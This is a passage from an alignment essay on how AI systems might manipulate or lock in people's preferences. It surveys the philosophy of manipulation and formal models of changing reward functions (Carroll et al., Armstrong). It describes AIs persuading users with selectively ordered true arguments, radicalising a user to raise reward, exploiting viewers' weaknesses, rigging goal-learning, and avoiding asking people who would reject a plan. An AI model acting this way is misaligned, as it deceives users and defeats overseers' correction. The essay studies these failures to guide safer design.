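A more common complaint is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, he seems to support her autonomy. Yet helping her in some other way would have been better, so loss of autonomy may not fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. Sarah Buss doubts the connection more generally, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person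 would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it.

Massimo Renzo's explanation is that manipulators use a person's capacity to act for reasons as a means to the manipulators' ends. He applies this even when the end is the person's happiness, because the manipulator still imposes that end. The explanation fits an AI that argues people into being easy to please, but it fits less well if the AI operates directly on their brains.

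Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. For example, an interrogator seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. This matters to designers because an AI that weighs the wrong of manipulation against everything else may conclude that enough endorsed value outweighs it.

### The fox and the grapes

Endorsement can also seem to lose its authority when nobody has manipulated anyone. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied desires would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster objects that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying preferences could not tell us what to do.

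LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, people adapt their preferences unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This differs from the discipline of a Buddhist who sets out to want less. Like the AI in the utility table, unconscious adaptation moves people's desires towards whatever is available.

If the fox's indifference doesn't justify depriving him of grapes, the history of an endorsement can weaken it even if no one did anything wrong. But adapting to circumstances doesn't always weaken an endorsement. A man who loses his sight and gradually comes to care more about music than painting has also adapted, perhaps without noticing, and it would be insulting to tell him that his love of music doesn't count. The fox could be said to differ because he is missing something good, but that relies on a standard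 beyond his present desires. Anyone who relies on history alone has to say which histories are acceptable.

### Why some change must be allowed

A rule that discounted every endorsement shaped by outside influence would discount nearly all of them. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) gives the strongest argument that people's values must be able to change. Human minds are limited, and nobody starts life with an attitude to everything they will ever meet. When people face something genuinely new, they can form an attitude to it only by changing their values in some way.

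Ammann gives the example of Clara, who at first thinks honesty means not knowingly saying false things, and later decides it also rules out deceiving people in other ways. Clara could have refined the value differently, for instance by working out when white lies are acceptable. Similarly, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace.

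Ammann argues that if these values had been present all along and merely unfolded, the child would already have needed some representation of everything it would ever value, which is hard to believe of a limited mind. The reply that only instrumental values change may fit someone who learns to love poetry as a new source of pleasure, but it is less convincing for Clara, who doesn't seem to have revised her idea of honesty to get more of something else.

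People also seek out changes they can't fully understand beforehand. Ammann draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can alter people's values in ways they could not have imagined. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which someone tries to acquire a value after glimpsing what might be good about it. For example, a person may want to appreciate haute cuisine before they can enjoy it. An AI that refused to help would hold that person to their present tastes, a small case of lock-in.

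So a test of legitimate change has to allow education and aspiration but rule out manipulation. Theories of autonomy help less than one might expect. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that changing preferences raise about autonomy.

### An AI that tells only the truth

Suppose Ruth wants the river near her home restored because she cares about the river. An AI that aims for her endorsement could restore it in twenty years or build her a swimming pool in a month. It knows 3,000 true arguments relevant to the choice and can predict how she would respond to any series of them. There are about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose and order ten of them. The AI picks the series most likely to leave her wanting the pool.

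Ruth thinks carefully about each argument and ends up caring little about the river. She would still endorse the pool after hearing the other 2,990 arguments, because the ones she heard first have changed how she weighs the rest. The AI has told no lies and put no pressure on her. The main tests of legitimate change disagree about what it did:

| Test | Does it catch the AI? |
|---|---|
| Did Ruth consent beforehand? | Only if she knew how the AI would choose the arguments |
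| Did the change come through her own reasoning? | No |
| Could she have corrected its course? | Only if this requires knowing that the AI was steering her |
| Would she endorse the method once she learned of it? | Probably, if one asks her before her values change |
| Would she have ended up with other values if the AI's scoring had been different? | Yes |

Ruth would gladly agree to hear some true arguments, but she would probably refuse to hear arguments chosen because they make her easier to please. The result of a consent test therefore depends on how fully someone describes the method to her. The test is also too strict in other cases, since prospective parents can't consent in detail to a change they can't imagine, and small children can't consent to their upbringing.

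Asking whether Ruth used her own reasoning does not reveal the manipulation, because the AI relied on her to reason well. Renzo allows for manipulation that works through good reasoning, but he also requires the manipulator to undermine Ruth's response to the reasons she has. If her reasons depend on her dispositions, she now has good reasons to want a pool. Noggle's point about attention is more useful, because the AI made Ruth dwell on things that mattered less by the standards she started with.

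A defender of the AI might answer that any presentation has to put something first, which is also how people defend nudges, small changes to how someone presents a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this defense with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. Passengers will bump into each other whatever he does, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

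In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann counts a change as illegitimate if the person lacks the ability to determine and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes that ability. Ruth could have stopped reading or looked for other arguments at any point, but she took the ten arguments for a fair sample, so she had no reason to think she needed to. If having the ability is enough, even with no reason to use it, then the change the AI caused was not illegitimate by Ammann's definition.

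Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats an attempt at influence as a red flag for manipulation if Claude expects the person to be upset on learning of it. Claude is also supposed to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The AI would break that rule even though it said nothing untrue, because it gave Ruth a false impression of the balance of arguments.

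However, Ruth's answer to the disclosure question, like the programmer's opinion of his surgery, may depend on when she is asked. After the conversation, she may be grateful that the AI spared her twenty years of waiting. Telling her at the start would be safer than asking how she would react to being told, since she could then find the case for the river herself.

### Armstrong's optimization test

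Stuart Armstrong has suggested looking at the AI's effort instead of the person's opinion. It presumably takes an AI a lot of effort to give someone one particular set of values, and with a slightly different goal it would have put as much effort into producing another set. Armstrong admits that this "optimisation power" is hard to define, but one could look for its effects by changing the AI's scoring in ways that would make no difference if it could not influence people, and checking whether people end up with different values.

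If every score for a satisfied desire for X in the utility table is multiplied by ten, the AI now gets 200 for leaving the programmer as he is and 60 for rewriting him, so it leaves him alone. An AI that couldn't change what he wanted would supply X under either scoring. What he ends up wanting depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, which is evidence that the AI chose his desire for him.

The AI that persuaded Ruth also fails this comparison. If a restored river earned enough extra points, the AI would select arguments for the river, and she might end up more devoted to it than before. A teacher trying to give her a fair picture would choose the same arguments regardless of the points. Making the comparison doesn't require judging whether any single argument was misleading.

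Armstrong also found a serious gap in the comparison. An AI might turn Ruth into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. Because this would be useful to the AI under almost any scoring, her final values might be the same each time and the AI would pass. The comparison also flags some ordinary influences. Devout parents may raise children who would have had another faith if their parents had, and many people would not call this manipulation. The comparison therefore detects one kind of steering but doesn't show that the steering was wrong. Designers would also need an accurate simulation of Ruth, since they can't persuade the real one twice from the same starting point.

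### Does a bad history void the endorsement?

Suppose Ruth's neighbour, who was just like her, found the same ten arguments in the same order in a library book and also came to want a pool. If the two women now have the same values for the same reasons, it seems odd to count only one of their endorsements.

The claim that the AI wronged Ruth avoids this difficulty, because nobody did anything to her neighbour. The claim that Ruth's endorsement is void can still hold in a narrower form. A manipulated patient's consent doesn't give permission to the surgeon who manipulated her. Similarly, Ruth's endorsement might give no support to the AI that produced it, while a builder who had no part in the persuasion could rely on what she says she wants. On this reading, Ruth's values are still real, but the manipulator can't use them as a justification.

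### Writing the view into an AI

The narrower claim suggests changing the AI's score so that it gets no points for satisfying an endorsement it produced by unacceptable means. In the utility table, the 60 for supplying iron to the rewritten programmer would become 0, and the AI would do better to leave him alone. But a maximizer would then look for ways to change people's endorsements that still counted as acceptable. If any change counted as acceptable when people used their own reasoning, the maximizer would end up acting something like the AI that persuaded Ruth.

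If the score excluded endorsements that anyone had manipulated, the AI would also have a reason to protect people from other manipulators, perhaps by controlling what they read. A rule about the AI's own conduct avoids this. Anthropic's constitution contains a few hard constraints, which restrict what Claude does rather than giving it goals to promote. Honesty isn't among them, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In describing the *Model Spec*, OpenAI also mentions avoiding "steering users with an agenda".

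Someone still has to decide what such rules cover. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in people's use of language models, has a rating category for AI that changes a user's value judgments in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". The category includes confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without critical thought. Ruth did think critically, and people would dispute whether her new indifference to the river is authentic.

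*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. The method compares how a person's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. If Δₜ is the difference at time t, the constraint takes roughly this form:

- The sum of Δₜ over the whole period must not exceed a budget B.
- No single step may shift preferences by more than a maximum, δₘₐₓ.

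Such a limit would rule out what the AI did to Ruth if it moved her much further than a fair-minded tutor would have. It would also block a large change for the better. And an AI that still aims at easy endorsement could move her as far as the limit allows towards whatever she could most easily be brought to endorse, so the limit reduces the damage but doesn't remove the incentive.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the safeguards should become stricter as a system's power over preferences grows. Its list includes disclosure, reversibility, the chance to contest what the system does, independent measures of well-being, and reflective endorsement. Reflective endorsement is little use as a check on an AI that already optimizes for it. The other safeguards might work better, though "reversible" needs a careful definition. Ruth's change may be reversible in the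 sense that another set of arguments could undo it, but she no longer wants it undone.

### Approval of the methods

An AI could also change what people think of its methods. Before discussing the river, it could persuade Ruth that choosing arguments for their effect is harmless. It could truthfully say, for instance, that every teacher selects what to present and that no order of presentation is neutral. Once convinced, Ruth would consent in advance and would not be upset when told how the AI had chosen its arguments. Armstrong's comparison doesn't depend on her opinion, but designers might stop using it if the AI persuaded them too.

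The plan's success depends on its first step. If the AI selects the arguments about method for their effect on Ruth, it is already using the method she rejects, and a test that applies the standards she holds at that moment can catch it. If she hears a fair sample of the arguments and relaxes her standards anyway, it is hard to see what has gone wrong. So the constraint can be stable even though people's views about methods change, as long as the test catches the mildest influence that could loosen it. The test of whether Ruth used her own reasoning fails this condition, because the AI could argue her out of every other safeguard while passing it.

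A dispositional theorist also has to explain why the constraint matters, and might appeal to what people now disapprove of. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The remaining respondents don't necessarily approve, since they may just not have mentioned the subject. The figure also records only what people say now, whereas the theory depends on what they would disvalue under ideal conditions. Buss's example of love suggests that they would accept some manipulation even then. But it would be surprising if many people who understood what the AI did to Ruth wanted their own values chosen by price.

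This disapproval gives lasting support only on a rigid version of the theory, and even then enough of something good could seemingly outweigh it. The theorist can answer that people may value a rule as well as an outcome. Ruth may want the AI not to manipulate her even if manipulation would get her more of what she cares about, much as people want friends to keep promises even when breaking them would be slightly more useful. If that attitude survives reflection, the theory itself gives the AI a reason to treat the rule as a constraint.

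The theorist has then fixed a date after all, though only for people's standards about how others may influence them, and what they want can still develop. Fixing even these standards has a drawback. People once thought novels corrupted young readers, and a standard fixed then would have ruled out changes that few now regret.

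## Whose evaluation counts when preferences change

People's preferences can change, as can their standards about influence. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget the rule and order her a burger. The AI has to side with either the earlier Alice or the later one, even if it had nothing to do with her change of mind. But it may have caused the change by soothing her worries, having learned that this leaves her more satisfied than urging her to eat well. If the AI's success is measured by the later Alice's satisfaction, it had an incentive to change her preferences.

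*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses Alice's case to introduce a formal model of the problem. It compares eight rules for deciding whose evaluation an AI should serve and finds a serious fault in each.

### A model in which the person changes too

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their model has five parts:

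- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible conditions of the person.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and the person move into a particular new state and condition, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R(θ, xₜ) is the score that the person, when in condition θ, gives to step xₜ, which consists of the state at time t, the action and the state that follows.

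The condition θ includes anything that affects how someone scores a step, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. An action can change θ and therefore the scores. The person in each condition can score every step, including steps that happen while they are in a different condition. So Bob can object today to something an AI would do to him later, once he had come to like it.

If one plan were best by the scores of every version of the person, it wouldn't matter whose scores the AI used. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if there is no such plan. They also prove that once designers choose a rule for scoring whole sequences of events, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward. Choosing the rule is the hard part, even under the model's generous assumption that the AI knows every version's scores and how each action would change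 the person.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural condition. In that condition, Bob rates a step +10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step +100 if the AI shows him the theories and −100 if it does nothing.

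Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step. The first act of influence costs 100 points, because the original Bob scores it, but a conspiracy theorist scores each later one. The totals are:

| Number of steps | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over n steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10n and constant influence gives 100n − 200, so influence comes out ahead from the third step, and its lead keeps growing. After ten steps the totals are 100 and 800, but by the original Bob's scores the ten steps of influence are worth −1,000.

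Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible conditions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the AI can get a higher average score per step after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, changing the person is the best plan over a long enough period. This holds however much score the AI initially loses by making the change, because the loss happens only once.

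### The reluctant poet

Using a person's original scores throughout, the obvious remedy in Bob's case, can favor a life that the person later dislikes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of this from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI could motivate him to start. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it and scores every step −10.

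An AI that uses Derek's initial scores will turn him into a poet and keep him writing, because he initially wanted a life of poetry. After a hundred steps as a poet, Derek has given that life a total score of −1,000, but his new scores don't affect the AI's plan, which would be the same even if he gave each step −10,000.

On the rigid view, one fixed set of dispositions settles what is valuable. A defender of this view could answer that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. If he had imagined the life accurately and still wanted it, the AI would arguably be helping him do something difficult. But he might equally have given up the ambition if he had known what the life was like. Scoring by his initial preferences does not distinguish these cases unless the designers also idealize those preferences.

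### Eight ways to score the same life

In the formulas below, θ₀ is the person's condition at the start, θₜ is their condition at time t, and θₙ is their condition after all n steps. The AI maximizes the expected value of each sum. The last two columns describe the best plans for Bob and Derek, assuming that Bob starts in his natural condition and the AI plans at least three steps for him, and that Derek starts out ambitious.

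| Scoring rule | What the AI aims for | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Highest Σₜ R(θₜ, xₜ) | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Highest Σₜ R(θₙ, xₜ) | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet, then lets him stop at the last step |
| Initial | Highest Σₜ R(θ₀, xₜ) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shifts | Highest Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) · R(θ, xₜ) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
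| Constrained | Highest Σₜ R(θₜ, xₜ), provided the person develops as they would if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Highest R(θₜ, xₜ) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Highest Σₜ R(θ*, xₜ), for one chosen condition θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Unanimous improvement | Σₜ R(θ, xₜ) at least as high as under inaction for every θ, with no further gain possible for one θ except at another's expense | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

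Leaving people alone works well in these two examples, but some rules leave people alone almost everywhere.

### Scoring by the people who live through the outcome

The rationale for real-time scoring is that the person living through a moment is the one whose view of it matters. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use something close to it, since they add up clicks and other engagement as they occur. The rationale for final scoring is that people often judge their lives better in hindsight, but it gives an AI even more freedom to manipulate. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories just once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who, looking back, gives that step +100. Had the AI left him alone, he would have given the step +10. The sum leaves out the original Bob's objection, so influencing him raises the score from the first step.

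Final scoring also serves Derek badly. The highest-scoring plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. Once he stops, he becomes ambitious again and approves of all the time he spent writing, even though he disliked it at the time.

Both rules resemble the non-rigid view, on which the dispositions people have in an outcome settle what is valuable there. But they also assume that one can add up or compare scores from different standards. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which this assumption leads to a plan that nobody wants. A person in his original condition gives 5 to each step at which the AI does nothing and 0 to each step at which it influences him. After being influenced, he gives 25 to each step of inaction and 20 to each step of influence. In both conditions, he prefers the AI to do nothing, by five points.

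Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing him nine times and then doing nothing earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185, so an AI that uses real-time scoring influences him even though both versions of him prefer that it do nothing. This incentive comes from how high the second version's scores are. Subtracting 20 from each of them removes the incentive but leaves his preferences unchanged, since he still prefers inaction by five points.

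The second version may give higher scores because he is happier, and that may be a good reason to create him. But it is an argument for producing happiness rather than for doing what people endorse.

Adding up scores would also give each version of Bob a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew how the AI combined the scores, he could give the theories −10,000 instead of −100. The conspiracy theorist could respond with an equally large positive score, and both would have a reason to keep going to greater extremes.

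### Initial preferences and lock-in

Initial scoring comes closest to the rigid view, with the date fixed at the moment the AI starts work. The idea is that an AI has no reason to give people new preferences if it earns nothing for satisfying them. But as Derek's case shows, it may still change people's preferences as a means to something else. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. His situation then improves from −1 to 0 by the original Charlie's standard, but the anxious Charlie, who now wants three units, scores it at −5.

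Initial scoring can also cause lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural condition, the AI would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist despite his objections. Periodically asking him for his preferences again might not help, because if the AI has kept him in one condition, he may repeat the preferences that go with it.

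Carroll and colleagues describe a simulated kitchen, based on the video game Overcooked, in which the same robot might interfere with a person in opposite ways depending on how it is scored. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions, so someone who loves handling onions has more to enjoy. If the person starts out caring only about delivering soups, real-time scoring gives the robot a reason to block the plates until they start handling onions. Initial scoring gives it a reason to stop them from putting even one onion in a pot, because that would begin to change what they like.

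An AI can lock in users' preferences without blocking anyone from changing them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in its model of users and assistants. An assistant that closely fits a user's preferences wins their trust, so they use it more and it influences them more. That influence then holds them to the preferences the assistant had already learned.

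*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) extends the idea to whole populations. Language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce those beliefs in their output, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models, as we would expect from this feedback loop. But a loss of diversity is a much weaker result than lock-in, which the paper defines as a set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and persistent.

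Initial preferences can also become a poor guide when people aren't bound by them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined how people's moral preferences changed over time and trained models to predict them. The models' errors increased over time for participants whose answers and ways of deciding were unstable. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time. They might have worked out what mattered to them or become less careful, and an AI should update its target only in the first case.

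### Using inaction as a baseline

Designers could instead compare what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues define a person's natural development as the course their condition would take if the AI always did nothing. An AI influences the person if it changes how likely each possible course is. By this definition, accidental side effects count as influence.

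Natural-shifts scoring judges each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. It is meant to let people outgrow their initial preferences without giving the AI a reason to change them. But it doesn't protect Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so poetry keeps scoring well while he suffers. Similarly, clickbait attracts users at first and then disillusions them. They would still find it attractive if they had never seen it, so an AI that optimizes this score keeps showing it to them.

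Constrained scoring lets the AI serve people's preferences at each moment as long as it doesn't change how those preferences develop. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also rule out most of what a teacher or therapist does. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only plan that meets the constraint is to do nothing.

Unanimous improvement allows some influence. A plan is acceptable only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would score it at least as highly as inaction. The AI then chooses an acceptable plan that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which influences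 are legitimate.

The drawback is that any version of a person can veto a plan. Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, which seems right, but one eccentric version of a person could veto nearly everything. The number of possible vetoes also grows with the AI's power over people. If an AI could turn Taylor into someone who hated both careers, that version would have a veto too, even if the AI did not intend to create it. An AI powerful enough to reshape people thoroughly might therefore not be allowed to do anything.

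The baseline is also hard to define. A recommender system has to show people something, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. If an addict would stay addicted without the AI, helping him recover would count as a departure from his natural development.

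### A privileged evaluator

Privileged scoring uses one chosen condition, θ*, to judge everything. Its rationale is that if one version of the person has the right preferences, the AI should listen only to that version. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category, so privileged scoring naturally fits the view that manipulated endorsement was never ideal.

How well the rule works depends on the choice of θ*. The AI leaves Bob alone if θ* is his natural condition, but makes him a conspiracy theorist if that is the condition chosen as θ*. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could find the right θ* by studying people, because real people never reach ideal conditions and their answers mix preferences with errors and moods.

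The formula also assumes that idealization gives the same result whatever the AI does. Let I(θ) be the condition someone reaches by reflecting properly from condition θ. If reflection converges, I(θ) is the same for every starting point and can serve as θ*. If reflection diverges, the AI is maximizing the sum of R(I(θₜ), xₜ), which is real-time scoring with a reflection step added. If the conspiracy theorist would still want the theories after reflection, and the original Bob would still object to them, the totals in Bob's table might not change. Using only I(θ₀) would prevent this, but it requires choosing a date, as the rigid view does.

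### How far ahead the AI plans

Influencing Bob raises the AI's overall score only when the AI looks at least three steps ahead, so one possible remedy is myopic scoring, in which the AI looks just one step ahead. The rationale is that an AI that ignores future scores has no reason to raise them by changing people. A shorter horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible, such as teaching someone a complicated idea over many lessons. It can also keep influence from raising the AI's score, as in Bob's case.

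But a recommender with a short horizon also ignores the later drawbacks of influence. Clickbait attracts attention at first but gradually erodes trust, so a myopic recommender shows it to users who still trust it, whereas one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. With a longer horizon, however, a recommender might learn that addictive habits keep people watching. Changing the horizon can therefore remove one incentive and introduce another.

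No safe length need exist even for a single kind of influence. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time:

| Steps the AI plans | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better strategy for the AI only if it plans between six and fifteen steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the better strategy for every odd number of steps and no even number.

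It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender chooses each video by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction covers what happens later. If engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the results of the recommender's choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will approach the strategy of a system that plans the whole session.

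A later method, *MONA* (2025), keeps the one-step horizon and has an overseer consider the future when approving each step. In one experiment, an AI that had always exploited a flaw in its reward learned the desired behavior under MONA in about as many steps as an AI starting from scratch. The method removes the reward for plans that work only over several steps, but an AI could still gain by making a single step look better to the overseer than it is.

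### When help and manipulation have the same numbers

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone +10 and a nudge −100. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates nudges +100 and their absence −100. She also then wants the AI to nudge her when she is tired, though she knows she won't welcome it at the time.

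Diana's scores, the actions available and the effects of those actions are all identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only this information must treat them alike. If the right thing is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no such rule can be right in both cases. Under real-time scoring, the AI nudges Diana and makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, while under unanimous improvement it leaves both as they are. Carroll and colleagues do not assume that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

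The model omits the fact that Bob comes to believe falsehoods and Diana doesn't, but adding this wouldn't determine how much it should matter. Designers would still have to decide whether false beliefs discredit Bob's later scores, and whether Diana's energy makes her a better judge or only a more enthusiastic one. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change from one condition to another, which their model does not do directly. Diana could then approve of becoming energized by a nudge while Bob rejected becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would help represent the view that the error lies in how people were changed, although Diana's opinion of the change may also depend on when the AI asks her.

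*Constructive Alignment* builds on this model but rejects unanimous improvement as too cautious. It proposes limiting how far an AI may shift people's preferences, along with several other constraints. The AI should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences, or set their short-term wants against their deeper values. It should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Finally, people should endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it from their final state.

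The last of these constraints has the same weakness as final scoring, because Bob, the conspiracy theorist, endorses the change in himself. The constraint on factual beliefs would rule out what the AI did to Bob if his theories are false. But it wouldn't stop an AI from rewriting Yudkowsky's programmer, whose love of iron doesn't have to depend on a false belief. Only the limit on total influence seems likely to stop that, and the designers have to decide where to set it. According to the paper, such decisions are normative commitments that the mathematics can make explicit but can't settle.

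### Learning a goal without steering it

This section has so far assumed that the AI knows every version's preferences. In practice, it would have to learn them while acting, which gives it a chance to influence what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues, who illustrated a riggable learning process with the example of a child choosing between two parents' career advice, set out two conditions for preventing this influence.

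A learning process is unriggable if the AI can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. Let h be a complete history of the AI's actions and observations, and let E(R | h) be the average of the reward functions the AI might adopt after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if Σₕ P(h | π) · E(R | h) is the same for every policy π the AI could follow, and if this remains true from any point the AI might reach.

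The stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward function R depends only on facts about the world that the AI's actions don't affect. If μ stands for a way the world might be and h for the AI's experience so far, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h). The AI's experience then affects its goal only by giving it evidence about which world it is in.

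Suppose the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Asking either parent gives the same chance of each answer, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which one the child asks, not on any fact fixed beforehand, so the process is influenceable.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and the AI's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the average goal hasn't changed. But the AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An AI might similarly leave the overall popularity of two outcomes unchanged while arranging for people to want each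 one in the situations where it is easiest to supply.

Riggable processes are worse. Suppose the child knows that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, and that asking the mother loses one point whichever career becomes the goal. The child still asks her, because her answer makes banking the goal and earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while the father's would make medicine the goal and earn only 1. Asking the father would have been better by either standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabelling the reward functions of any riggable process can make it produce a sacrifice of this kind. The result resembles the case in which real-time scoring led an AI to influence someone against the wishes of both versions of him.

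They also trained simulated agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. In one version, the agent could tell that both parents would say "doctor". As long as it didn't ask, it treated the two careers as equally likely goals, so it avoided both parents and took the money. It earned 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the parents' standard, under which it could have earned 0.9. An AI that expects people to reject its plan could have the same reason not to ask them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can rewrite their reward directly. A plain reward maximizer will do so if rewriting guarantees more reward than any honest course of action.

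Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with an envelope. If designers tell an AI to maximize the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change it. If they tell it to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own. But they can instead specify the reward function that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

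The last instruction resembles natural-shifts scoring and has similar limits. It keeps the AI from choosing its own standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the standard is good or that the AI will leave people as they are. Initial scoring is also uninfluenceable if Derek's ambition at the start is a settled fact, yet scoring him that way makes him miserable. The instruction also weakens people's control over the AI. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while the AI is running. Designers would therefore have to get much of it right in advance, and protecting it from the AI's influence may also prevent people from correcting it later.

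An AI can manipulate people without changing their preferences, so even a complete answer to whose evaluation counts would not address all manipulation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that chooses one video a day from a thousand and earns a point whenever the user watches it to the end. Users have fixed preferences and fixed weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and both affect whether they finish a video. A system given both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but their average score was about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. A system that always chose the video users would most enjoy got them to finish 46%, with an average score of about +3. The first system got more videos finished because it could exploit users' weaknesses. Nobody's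 preferences changed in the simulation, so the initial, real-time and final users would all agree on how good each video was.

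## Whether an evaluator can be shielded from the optimizer

Choosing whose evaluation counts doesn't stop an AI from influencing that evaluator. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considers several rules against such influence for the AI that would make its programmer want iron atoms, and argues that none of them works.

### The argument against patches

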